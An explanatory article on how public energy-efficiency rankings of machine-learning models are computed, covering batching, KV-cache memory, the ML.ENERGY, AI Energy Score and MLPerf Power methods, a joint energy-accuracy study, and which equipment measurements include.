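# Energy-efficiency rankings of machine-learning models and how to compare models fairly

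## What an energy ranking is and what the reader needs to know first

An energy ranking orders machine-learning models by the electricity they use for a specified task, such as answering one question or making one picture. Universities and companies publish these rankings as online leaderboards, mostly for models whose parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model, also called weights) anyone can download and run. The rankings cover inference, which is running a trained model to answer a request. Training also uses energy, but only once per model, while inference uses it for every request. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) states that roughly three fifths of the energy Google reports for machine learning goes to inference.

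A buyer or developer usually consults a ranking to find out which model uses the least energy. That can't be answered until they specify the task, the hardware and how good the answers have to be. Suppose a company is considering two invented models, A and B, for its help desk. On a new GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the computation when such models run), A uses 100 joules per customer question and B uses 150. On long mathematics problems, though, A writes much longer workings and uses 3,000 joules to B's 2,000. On an older GPU with less memory, A can serve only a few customers at a time and uses 200 joules per customer question, compared with 170 for B. And if A gets 60% of customer questions right when the company needs 80%, it is unsuitable however little energy it uses.

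Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of inference energy and found that figures for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because the studies counted different equipment and different units of work.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A GPU that draws 400 watts for nine seconds uses 3,600 joules, which is one watt-hour (Wh). Rankings compare energy, not power, and a GPU that draws more power can use less energy if it finishes sooner. A faster GPU that draws 700 watts but finishes the same job in four seconds uses only 2,800 joules. Some studies report kilowatt-hours per 1,000 requests, which gives the same number as watt-hours per request.

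Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer with extended reasoning and 124 Wh for a short video clip. These values are rough, because the published range for the chat answer is 0.16 to 0.99 Wh and the reasoning value is based almost entirely on one modelling study.

### How a language model answers a request

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. It answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until a special token marks the end. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the model, the first of which processes the prompt.

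The two phases load the GPU differently. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, so the GPU's calculating units are the bottleneck. In decode, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains, the GPU rereads the model's parameters at every step and does relatively little computation with them. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes (GB). To write a single token for a single user, the GPU has to read all 64 GB, and its calculating units are idle for most of that time. Power readings show the effect. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the language model Llama 3.1 70B ran its GPUs far below their maximum power, while an image generator ran them close to it.

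Servers get around this by batching, which means handling several requests in the same pass. The batch size is the number of requests in progress at once. With a batch size of 100, reading those 64 GB once yields 100 tokens instead of one. Current servers use continuous batching, in which a waiting request starts as soon as another finishes, so short answers do not have to wait for long ones.

Memory limits how far this can go. To write each new token, the model refers back to every earlier token of the prompt and the answer. Rather than recompute those tokens each time, the server stores two lists of numbers for each of them in every layer of the model, a key and a value. This store is the KV cache. For a text of ℓ tokens, the formula in *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts its size at

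M = 2 × L × ℓ × d × (h_kv / h) × b

where L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent one token inside it), b is the number of bytes per stored number, and h_kv / h is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of attention heads, the parallel units that do the looking back. Several attention heads can share one set of keys and values, which makes the fraction smaller than one.

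Suppose a model has 64 layers, a width of 8,192, one key-value head for every eight attention heads, and two bytes per number. Each token then takes about 0.26 MB of memory, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs 0.26 GB and one of 8,000 tokens needs 2.1 GB. If the GPU has 40 GB free after the parameters are loaded, it can hold about 150 of the short texts at once but only 19 of the long ones.

The invented model A had this problem on the older GPU, and real models can have it too. Chung, Liu and colleagues compared two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion. Mini's cache takes three times as much memory as Small's, which limits its batch size. With enough requests to serve, Small can therefore use less energy than Mini, even though it is the larger model.

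### Why answers cost less when a GPU serves many at once

A GPU's power has two components. Dynamic power follows the computing and memory activity and falls to zero when there is none. Static power flows for as long as the device is on. An A100, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, draws 40 to 60 watts when idle and 300 to 400 at full load, according to Chowdhury, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Calculus*. They write the energy of a job as

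E = s × T + d

where s is the static power, T is how long the job takes and d is the dynamic energy.

If the static power s is 60 watts, an answer that has the GPU to itself for 10 seconds uses 600 joules of static energy. If 20 answers run together and the crowding stretches the time to 15 seconds, they use 900 joules of static energy, or 45 per answer. The dynamic energy per answer also falls, because the batch shares the work of reading the parameters. But each request still needs its own arithmetic and its own cache, so the saving levels off as the batch grows. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements in which larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Batching also adds delay, and every user in the example waits 15 seconds instead of 10.

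An idle GPU draws more power when a program is loaded than when none is. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded an L40S, another NVIDIA GPU, drawing about 110 watts while a program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts after the program ended. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, traced this kind of overhead to the GPU's clock, which stays at full speed while a program holds the device open. This added 26 to 67 watts per GPU across four types of GPU, and the amount of memory in use made no measurable difference. A service with irregular traffic uses a lot of energy this way. When Lei and colleagues replayed five records of industry traffic, the loaded-but-inactive state accounted for between 7% and 65% of GPU energy. A test that keeps the server constantly busy records almost none of this idle energy use.

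All this is why Yang and Armour write that energy per token is "not a property of the model alone".

### Dense models, mixtures of experts, reasoning and images

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are the active parameters. Developers often put both counts in the name. Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. Chung, Wu and colleagues found that it used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense Qwen 3 32B, a model of nearly the same total size. The total still matters because all the parameters must fit in memory. Qwen 3 235B A22B has only about 22 billion active parameters, but it used more energy per token than the dense 32B model because it had to run on more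 GPUs.

Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate thinking before the answer. Those extra tokens use energy whether or not the user sees them. In the same study, Qwen 3 32B averaged 627 tokens and 95 joules per answer in ordinary conversation with reasoning off. On graduate-level science questions with reasoning on, it averaged 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules, which is 11 times as many tokens and 23 times as much energy. Each token used about twice as much energy because longer texts need a larger KV cache, which cut the largest possible batch from 512 requests to 128. The task changed along with the mode, so the comparison overstates the effect of reasoning alone.

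Because one set of weights can give such different energy figures, each figure describes a *serving configuration*, which is a model together with its reasoning mode, number format (how many bits the server uses for each parameter), hardware and server settings. Yang and Armour use the term a little more narrowly. They got 134 configurations from 86 sets of weights, largely by counting each reasoning mode separately.

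Most of the image and video generators in energy rankings are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it in each of a series of steps. Every step is a full pass through the model, so energy use rises in proportion to the number of steps. It also grows with the size of the picture. Parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to energy use. In tests by Chung, Wu and colleagues, Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps by default while the larger model ran 28.

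### The Pareto front

Buyers rarely care only about energy, so they need a rule for comparing models on two measures at once. Suppose one model uses 100 joules per answer and gets 70% of answers right, a second uses 200 joules and gets 85% right, and a third uses 250 joules and gets 80% right. A buyer who cares only about energy and accuracy should rule out the third, because the second uses less energy and is more accurate. The choice between the first and second depends on whether 15 more correct answers per hundred are worth twice the energy.

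Those two make up the Pareto front, the set of options that are not dominated. An option is *dominated* if another option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The same rule applies with time in place of accuracy. A server answers faster with small batches but uses less energy per answer with large ones, so both settings can be on the front.

Definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. Chung, Liu and colleagues drop a configuration only if another has both lower energy and lower time. Yang and Armour also drop one if another matches it on one measure and beats it on the other. The second definition is more useful for choosing a configuration because it removes options that take more energy or time with no improvement in the other.

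### From *Green AI* to public leaderboards

The case for reporting efficiency alongside accuracy goes back to *Green AI*, a 2019 essay by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2020. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 75% to 90% of them, depending on the conference, aimed mainly at better accuracy. They proposed comparing models by the number of arithmetic operations rather than by electricity use, arguing that electricity use depends on the hardware and so does not allow a fair comparison.

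Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, measured energy instead of relying on operation counts. They released software that records an experiment's energy use as it runs, and used it to show that operation counts for image classifiers were often uncorrelated with measured energy. Of 100 papers they sampled from a 2019 conference, only one reported energy. They also set up a small energy leaderboard for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Electricity use depends on the machine, and operation counts do not reliably predict it, so the leaderboards that followed measured energy on fixed hardware.

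In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023; conference version 2024), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell published the first broad survey of the energy used for inference. They ran 88 models on ten tasks, with 1,000 requests per dataset, and repeated each run ten times. Average energy per request ranged from 0.002 Wh for classifying text to 2.9 Wh for generating an image, and the kind of task explained more of the variation than model size did.

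The difference between tasks is too large to be an artefact, but the absolute figures come from an unusual setup. Requests ran one at a time, without batching. Each model ran on one A100 in a machine with eight, and the readings included the idle power of the other seven. At 40 to 60 watts each, those seven draw 280 to 420 watts, about as much as the working one at full load.

Public leaderboards for language models date from 2023, when LLM-Perf appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A group at the University of Michigan built the ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, which at first included a blind test. According to the University of Michigan's *Power-hungry AI*, visitors picked the better of two anonymous answers, then saw how much energy each had taken to generate and could change their minds. The AI Energy Score, with ratings for ten tasks, followed in 2025. According to The ML.ENERGY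 Newsletter (2026), ML.ENERGY's third version came out in February 2026 and added reasoning models and a newer generation of GPUs.

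## How the main public rankings are computed

ML.ENERGY and the AI Energy Score both report GPU energy per request, but their figures for the same model can differ severalfold. ML.ENERGY measures a server handling many requests at once, while the AI Energy Score measures one request at a time. MLPerf Power, the energy part of an industry benchmark, measures the energy use of whole machines and compares machines more than models.

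### ML.ENERGY

The University of Michigan group launched its leaderboard in July 2023 with only chat models. The leaderboard is meant for people who run models and can change how they run them. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) presents the software and the leaderboard as tools for developers who want to lower costs and reduce strain on the power grid.

Each measurement starts from a set of requests typical of the task. Chung, Liu and colleagues tested chat with ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and coding with EvalPlus, a set of programming problems. They tested image generators with PartiPrompts, a list of picture descriptions. The language models run on data-centre GPUs using vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to serve such models. The group's own software library, Zeus, measures the GPUs' energy use.

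With continuous batching, no meter can tell how much energy went into any one request, so the benchmark works with averages. It submits all the requests at once. vLLM admits as many as a maximum batch size that the tester has set, and the rest wait in a queue. Chung, Liu and colleagues use the term *steady state* for the period in which this queue keeps the batch full. They leave out the start of the run, when the batch is still filling, and the end, when the queue has run dry and fewer requests share the GPU's static power. The published figure is

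energy per request = (steady-state energy / steady-state tokens) × mean output tokens

where the steady-state tokens are those that the server writes during the steady state, and the mean is the average length of an answer.

Suppose a test has 2,000 requests and the answers average 600 tokens, for a total of 1.2 million tokens. During the steady state, the server draws an average of 500 watts for 500 seconds, using 250,000 joules, and generates 1 million tokens. Each token then takes 0.25 joules and each request 150 joules, or about 0.04 Wh.

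The steady-state formula keeps the size of the dataset from affecting the result, as it would under the simpler method of dividing the energy of the whole run by the number of requests. Suppose the other 200,000 tokens, from the filling and emptying of the batch, took 200 seconds at 400 watts. That adds 80,000 joules, and the simpler method gives 165 joules per request. With only 1,000 requests, the same filling and emptying would account for a larger share of the energy, and the simpler method would give 180. The steady-state formula gives 150 in both cases, which is closer to what a service with constant traffic would use.

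Qwen 3 32B uses 95 joules per conversational answer, which is 0.151 joules per token multiplied by 627 tokens.

The average energy per token hides some differences between tasks. The server uses energy to read prompts as well as to write answers, but the formula divides only by the tokens written, so a task with long prompts and short answers shows a high energy per token. The formula also assigns the same energy to every token. The measurement excludes some of the last tokens of the longest answers because the server writes them after the queue is empty. These tokens use more energy than average, so the result may be slightly low when answer lengths vary a lot.

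Energy per picture is easier to calculate for diffusion models, because all the pictures in a batch start and finish together. If a batch of eight takes 8,000 joules, each picture takes 1,000 joules.

Chung, Liu and colleagues derive these choices from four design principles:

- Results should carry over to other systems. The group meters only the GPU because data centres combine the same few GPU models with many different processors and memory types. Software can also read a GPU's energy without anyone having to touch the machine, which matters to people who rent their hardware.
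- The test should resemble a real service, which is the reason for using vLLM, data-centre GPUs and a full batch.
- The unit should be a whole response. Models given the same prompts write answers of different lengths. Mistral Large's were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, and a figure per token would miss that.
- Results should help someone decide what to do. The benchmark runs each model under many settings, the user enters the longest acceptable delay, and the software returns the setting that uses the least energy within that limit.

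ML.ENERGY also identifies the setting that uses the least energy within a given limit on delay. For a chatbot, Chung, Liu and colleagues suggest a limit of 100 milliseconds per token, or about 7.5 words a second, which keeps up with most readers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-energy setting within that limit took 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy than the fastest setting. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a limit of five seconds per picture, the reduction was 21%. Each model's energy use therefore varies with the delay allowed, and its place in the ranking can too.

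These savings don't affect the answers, because the settings change only how the GPUs carry out the calculation. That holds only within one model, and ML.ENERGY does not score answers, so a buyer cannot use it to find out whether a model that uses less energy is also worse.

The 2025 benchmark covered 40 models and six tasks on two generations of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H100. Testing on such hardware is expensive, so the group updates everything together instead of adding each new model as it appears. Version 3.0, the February 2026 update, added models including OpenAI's GPT OSS, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter. It also added a problem-solving task and a rewritten program for running the tests, which use H100 and B200 GPUs.

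*Where Do the Joules Go?* applies the same method to 46 models and seven tasks. Chung, Wu and colleagues varied the batch size and the number of GPUs for each model, which gave them 1,858 configurations, or about 40 per model. They used a 16-bit number format by default and treated an 8-bit version as a separate model if the developer had released one. They ran image and video generators with their default number of steps and picture size.

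Because each model has many possible configurations, most comparisons between models use only the one that consumes the least energy. Comparisons between GPUs use the lowest-energy configuration within a common limit on delay. Choosing configurations this way benefits models that can fit large batches into memory, as they would benefit in a well-run service. Requiring every model to run at the same batch size would remove that benefit. The more detailed comparisons exclude models that read images and video, because the server's CPU took so long to prepare the visual input that the GPU sat partly idle, making the GPU's energy use a poor measure of the model's efficiency.

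### The AI Energy Score

Salesforce announced the AI Energy Score together with Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. The first version came out in February 2025 and rated 166 models. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) compares the score's label of one to five stars to the energy ratings on household appliances. The label is for buyers as much as for engineers, and the AI Energy Score documentation includes sample contract clauses that require a supplier to disclose the rating.

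The ten tasks are text generation, summarisation, finding an answer in a given text, text classification, judging how similar two sentences are, image classification, object detection, speech recognition, image generation and image captioning. The team chose them by download counts on Hugging Face. Each task has 1,000 inputs, drawn in equal parts from three existing datasets. For text generation these are WikiText (Wikipedia articles), OSCAR (web pages) and UltraChat (chatbot dialogues). The text-generation inputs contain 369,139 tokens, or about 370 each. Two thirds of these inputs are passages to continue, which differ from the questions people ask a chatbot.

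Every model runs on NVIDIA H100 GPUs with a batch size of 1. The team chose that batch size to test all models under identical conditions, but ML.ENERGY's developers dispute the choice. The open-source tool CodeCarbon records the energy used in preprocessing, prefill and decode, and the benchmark adds the three together. The benchmark runs the 1,000 inputs ten times and averages the results. CodeCarbon also records the energy used by the CPU and main memory, but only GPU energy counts towards the score, which is published in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.

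All models within a task use the same number format, except those their developers have already compressed to fewer bits, which keep that setting. Text generation uses 16-bit numbers because the largest models would otherwise have needed more GPUs than the team had. The other nine tasks use 32-bit numbers.

Developers of closed models can run the same test themselves in a sealed software package and upload the logs.

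#### Size classes

The team sorts text generators into three classes and awards stars separately in each. Class A is for models that fit on one consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory, class B for those that fit on one 80 GB H100, and class C for those that need several GPUs. The documentation sets the limits at 20 billion parameters for class A and 66 billion for class B.

Those limits look twice as high as they should be. At two bytes per parameter plus the 20% overhead the documentation assumes, 24 GB holds 10 billion parameters and 80 GB holds 33 billion. The published formula seems to apply the saving from 16-bit numbers twice. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B is in class A, but its weights alone take about 28 GB at 16 bits, so it won't fit on a 24 GB card in the format the team tested.

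The mistake may also affect some results, because the rules require models in classes A and B to run on a single GPU. Mixtral 8×7B has about 47 billion parameters and needs over 90 GB at 16 bits. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard it used 615 Wh per 1,000 queries, compared with 56 Wh for the dense Yi-1.5-34B, although we would normally expect a mixture-of-experts model to do well. If the server had to keep moving weights in and out of GPU memory, that could explain the gap.

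Comparisons across classes are risky for a similar reason. Llama 2 70B has about twice as many parameters as Yi-1.5-34B but used 29 times as much energy. Part of that gap probably comes from several GPUs drawing static power for a single request.

#### What comes out on top

In December 2025, distilgpt2 ranked first on the text-generation list at 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries, or about 4.7 joules per query. It is a compressed version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and cannot reliably follow instructions. opt-125m and GPT-2 itself came next. Llama 3.1 8B, a more realistic choice for deployment, used 13 times as much energy as distilgpt2.

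Ranking by energy alone will always favour models like these. The documentation advises users to consider accuracy and speed as well, but the leaderboard doesn't show either.

Among small models, the list's order does not even reliably reflect size. SmolLM-360M used 8.10 Wh, while SmolLM-1.7B, with nearly five times as many parameters, used 7.64 Wh. An H100 handling one request at a time is mostly waiting, so energy use here probably depends more on how long each pass takes than on how much arithmetic it involves.

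The leaderboard's advertised 342,822-fold difference between its highest and lowest figures mostly reflects a difference in tasks. The lowest figure is for a tiny model that picks answers out of a text, and the highest is for a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length.

### How the AI Energy Score awards stars

The documentation gives two conflicting descriptions of how stars are assigned. According to one sentence, the team divides the range of energy readings for a task into five equal slices and gives each model the stars for its slice. According to the next, the 20% of models with the highest energy get one star and the 20% with the lowest get five, which means sorting the models into five groups of equal size.

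If five hypothetical models use 1, 2, 4, 20 and 100 Wh, each of the five equal slices of that range is 19.8 Wh wide, and the five-star slice ends at 20.8 Wh. Four models get five stars, the 100 Wh model gets one, and none gets two, three or four. If the team instead sorted the models into fifths, they would get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars, so the 20 Wh model would drop from five stars to two.

The leaderboard's stars match a division of the energy range into five equal slices. The 12 image generators use between 187 and 1,640 Wh per 1,000 pictures, so the five-star slice should end at 477 Wh. All seven models below that have five stars, whereas dividing the models themselves into fifths would have given five stars to two or three. The largest text generators from February 2025 follow the same pattern as the invented example. Four models between 1,649 and 1,870 Wh have five stars, and Cohere's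 Command R+, at 3,426 Wh, has one.

Because the star ratings divide a group's energy range into equal slices, the most energy-hungry model largely determines the other models' ratings. In text classification, the range extends to t5-11b at 27.79 Wh, so t5-base (4.13 Wh) and the small model distilbert-imdb (0.22 Wh) both get five stars despite a 19-fold difference in energy use. Five stars may therefore mean only that a model is far from the worst in its group, so a buyer should compare watt-hours instead.

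According to the documentation, each update should also recalculate old ratings to reflect the models now available. The December 2025 version had not done this, and its stars match separate calculations for the models tested in February and those tested in December. In class A, for example, Microsoft's phi-4, tested in February, has one star at 28.74 Wh despite using less energy than Google's gemma-3-4b-pt, which was tested in December and has four stars at 34.39 Wh.

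Pooling the two groups would correct the order, but it would also show how unstable the stars are. The pooled range would run from 1.31 Wh for distilgpt2 to 81.82 Wh for a newcomer, IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny. Phi-4 would rise from one star to four because someone had tested that one very inefficient model, and gemma-3-4b-pt would drop to three.

#### The December 2025 version

According to the documentation, updates are planned about every six months, but the second version came ten months after the first and appears to be the latest. Its main addition was reasoning. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) describes tests of 40 open models on the same hardware, with prompts ranging from simple factual questions to hard mathematics. Models with reasoning on used, on average, 30 times as much energy as models that lacked it or had it switched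 off.

The leaderboard has a separate list and separate star ratings for reasoning, so a model can appear twice. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus has five stars for ordinary text generation, at 18 Wh per 1,000 queries, and two stars for reasoning, at 9,462 Wh. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has three entries in the reasoning list, for low, medium and high effort, at 5,313, 6,586 and 8,504 Wh. In these cases the leaderboard rates serving configurations, although the first column is headed "Model".

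### MLPerf Power

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks, in which makers of chips and servers show how fast their systems run a fixed set of models. Companies can also report energy use through an optional addition, MLPerf Power. The company attaches a power analyser to the machine and measures the power the whole system draws, including its processors, memory and fans. A system that draws 6,000 watts while it completes 20 requests a second uses 300 joules per request. Some results use the inverse, requests per joule.

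The system also has to reach a minimum accuracy on each workload. Without that rule, a company could improve its energy figure by compressing the model until its answers got worse. But two systems that both reach the minimum count as equal in quality, even if one is more accurate. ML.ENERGY and the AI Energy Score don't require a minimum accuracy.

MLPerf holds the model fixed and lets companies choose the hardware and software, whereas the two leaderboards test different models on the same hardware. MLPerf Power can help someone choose a server for a model they have already picked. It is little use for picking the model, because each task includes only a few models and sometimes just one.

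Energy results are also scarce. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) mentions two power submissions in the September 2025 round, one from Lenovo for a data-centre system and one from GATEOverflow for an edge system, which runs models outside a data centre. MLCommons published results for a newer round, v6.1, on September 16, 2026. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) lists Llama 2 70B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 and a video generator among the workloads that AMD and its partners entered. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the newest round still includes a language model that few buyers would consider.

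### Yang and Armour's study of energy and accuracy

None of these rankings measures both the accuracy and the energy use of a wide range of models in the same test. Yang and Armour, at the University of Oxford, did this in October 2026 for their 134 serving configurations. The models come from eleven families, and half are dense and half are mixtures of experts. They have 0.8 to 400 billion parameters and came out between July 2024 and August 2026.

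Each configuration was run on seven benchmarks, which test instruction following, general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics (one general set and one from a school competition), programming and the use of software tools. Fixed rules score the answers, so the results do not depend on another model's judgement. Two benchmarks are small enough that chance could affect the scores, so each configuration was run on them more than once. Answers are limited to between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. If a model reaches the limit before giving its final answer, the question is marked wrong.

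Yang and Armour measured the GPUs' energy use while the models answered these same questions. The energy and accuracy figures therefore come from the same answers, rather than from a separate energy test and a published accuracy table.

Yang and Armour ran vLLM servers at saturation without setting a batch size. They kept vLLM's default limit on simultaneous requests, which is 256 on some of their machines and up to 1,024 on others, and always had 1.5 times that many requests outstanding. Like ML.ENERGY, they left out the start and end of each run, in their case the first 10% and the last 15% of the active period.

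The models are sorted into three groups by memory budget, each with its own reference machine: a GeForce RTX 5090 (a consumer card) for 32 GB, an RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation card) for 96 GB, and a server with eight H100s for 512 GB. The main comparison covers 82 configurations on these three machines. The 96 GB group was also run on three other platforms to check whether changing the hardware alters the ranking.

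The ranking combines a model's energy use on seven benchmarks into one figure by taking the geometric mean, which is the seventh root of the product of the seven values. With only two benchmarks, a model that used 1 Wh on one and 100 Wh on the other would have an ordinary average of 50.5 Wh, and halving the smaller value would barely change it. The geometric mean would be 10 Wh, and halving either value would lower it to 7.1 Wh. In the real data, programming accounts for more than a quarter of the summed energy and instruction following for 3% to 5%, so a plain sum would reflect programming much more than instruction following. The choice of method hardly affects the ranking, though, as the rank correlation between the two methods (a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree on order) was at least 0.985.

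Yang and Armour report energy and accuracy separately and do not rank models by the ratio of the two, because a ratio can favour a model that uses little energy but gets most questions wrong. A model like distilgpt2 could do well on such a ratio.

The design leaves out closed models, open models above 400 billion parameters and servers with light traffic. The main results include only GPU energy.

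### The rankings side by side

Chung, Liu and colleagues, who develop ML.ENERGY, object that the AI Energy Score's batch size of 1 does not reflect how companies deploy models. They also criticise LLM-Perf, the older leaderboard on Hugging Face, because it reports energy per token and so does not account for differences in answer length. In their view, MLPerf Power excludes anyone who rents a machine, because it requires physical access, and tests too few models to show how a model's design affects its energy use. But they write that "none of these efforts are fundamentally wrong" and that the projects serve different purposes.

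The AI Energy Score team objects that Zeus, the software behind ML.ENERGY, is limited to open models and depends on researchers to take the measurements themselves. It also objects that MLPerf treats energy as optional.

Most of these criticisms are fair, and they matter to different readers. Someone planning a busy chat service will learn more from ML.ENERGY because its test resembles that service. The AI Energy Score covers more kinds of task, including speech recognition and object detection, and its batch size of 1 suits a model that handles one request at a time. A company choosing between servers needs measurements of complete machines. Only Yang and Armour's study shows how accuracy varies with energy across many models.

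| | ML.ENERGY | AI Energy Score | MLPerf Power | Yang and Armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Models and server settings | Models | Complete systems | Serving configurations |
| Equipment metered | GPU | GPU | Whole system | GPU |
| Batch size | Many sizes, each kept full | 1 | Submitter's choice | As many requests as the server admits |
| Unit | Joules per response | Wh per 1,000 queries, plus stars | Energy per request, or requests per joule | Wh per benchmark attempt |
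| Hardware | H100 and B200 (version 3.0) | H100 | Submitter's choice | Six platforms, from one consumer GPU to eight H100s |
| Accuracy | Not measured | Not measured | Minimum for each workload | Measured on the same answers as the energy |

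## Choosing what equipment to meter

Of these four efforts, only MLPerf Power meters more than the GPU. Running a model also uses electricity for the server's processors, memory and fans, for cooling the building, and for spare servers that the operator keeps running for busy hours. A study's *measurement boundary* is the equipment whose energy it counts. A narrower boundary makes models easier to compare but leaves out more of the electricity the operator pays for.

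### From the GPU outwards

Chung, Liu and colleagues meter only the GPU because GPU readings are portable and because GPUs account for 50% to 70% of the power provisioned in a data centre. This still leaves a lot of electricity uncounted.

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much power each part of a server draws when running a language model. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and tested it on coding tasks with software tools, mathematics problems, and a chat service with many users. During the coding tasks, the server drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs used 785 watts, the two CPUs 333 and the memory 14. The other 274 watts went mainly to fans and power-conversion losses.

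The GPUs' share stayed between 55% and 59% for all three kinds of work, which suggests that it depends mostly on the machine. This server has unusually powerful processors for a machine with only two GPUs, so the share may well be higher on other servers. Luo and colleagues had no external meter to check the total against.

Running a model also uses energy outside the server. Operators keep spare machines switched on for traffic peaks and breakdowns, and only the operator can measure their energy use, because a benchmark has no spare machines. Cooling and power distribution use energy too. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. Google's average PUE of 1.09 means that overhead adds 9% to the equipment's energy. This percentage is the same for all models that run in the same building,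 so PUE can't change their ranking.

Making the hardware also takes energy, but only once, and rankings leave it out. Each answer's share of that energy depends on how long the hardware lasts and how many answers it produces in that time. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) reports that many studies conclude that running AI systems causes more emissions than making the equipment.

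### Google's measurement of a whole service

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy of text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant while the service was running. They read the power draw at each machine's power supply and recorded how long the machine was assigned to a model, including time spent idle. The total energy is

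E = sum over machines and hours of (P × t × PUE)

where P is the machine's power and t is the time assigned. They divided this by the number of prompts served over a day or longer. The count included the smaller models that sort and route prompts behind the scenes.

For May 2025 the result was 0.24 Wh for the median prompt:

| Component | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that run the model) | 0.14 | 58% |
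| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

To imitate a typical benchmark, Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh by counting only the accelerators in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. The accelerators' share of the study's full figure is 0.14 Wh, though people often quote 0.10 Wh instead. The difference between 0.10 and 0.14 Wh comes from where the prompts ran, and the difference between 0.14 and 0.24 Wh comes from what equipment is counted. The study's finding that the full method gives 2.4 times as much energy combines both differences, and the choice of equipment alone accounts for a factor of 1.7.

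The median of 0.24 Wh is one model's average. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt. A small number of prompts use far more energy, so the average over all prompts is probably higher, and multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably understate the service's total.

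The 0.24 Wh figure excludes hardware manufacture, but the study does estimate the carbon emissions from it. Manufacture and Google's direct emissions together add 0.010 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt to the 0.023 grams from electricity. The electricity figure takes into account the clean energy Google buys. If it were based on the average emissions of the grids Google draws on, it would be about 0.083 grams, and manufacture would make up a much smaller share of the total.

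This is a company's study of its own service, and outsiders can't repeat it, but it is still the best evidence on what a GPU reading leaves out of a large service's full electricity use. The ratios between the components will probably stay accurate longer than the 0.24 Wh total. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so the total could be well out of date, although longer answers may have pushed it back up. Bahi still used the 0.24 Wh figure in October 2026.

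### When the boundary changes the order

Yang and Armour ran the same models on several machines, including the RTX PRO 6000, a separate graphics card, and the GB10, a small desktop computer whose processor, GPU and shared memory are in one package. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 if you count only the GPU, but 1.03 times as much if you count the whole package.

The GPU readings cover different components on the two machines. The RTX PRO 6000's sensor measures the whole graphics card, including its memory, while the GB10's measures only the power supplied to the GPU and excludes the memory, which is elsewhere in the package. The GPU used 59% of the GB10's package energy, the processor cores 10%, and the memory and everything else 31%. The GPU-only comparison therefore includes memory energy for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the GB10.

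The package comparison has the opposite fault, because it includes the GB10's processor but not the one in the RTX PRO 6000's host machine. Without its processor cores, the GB10's figure is about 0.93 times the RTX PRO 6000's. Adding the host processor to the RTX PRO 6000's figure instead would probably put the GB10 further ahead. A 3% difference is also smaller than the sensors' error. The safest conclusion is that the GB10's apparent 39% saving is mostly due to the choice of which equipment to measure.

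The size of the correction varies by machine. NVIDIA's GH200 also combines a processor and a GPU, but its GPU reading includes the GPU's memory. The wider boundary raised the ratio on the GH200 only from 0.64 to 0.73.

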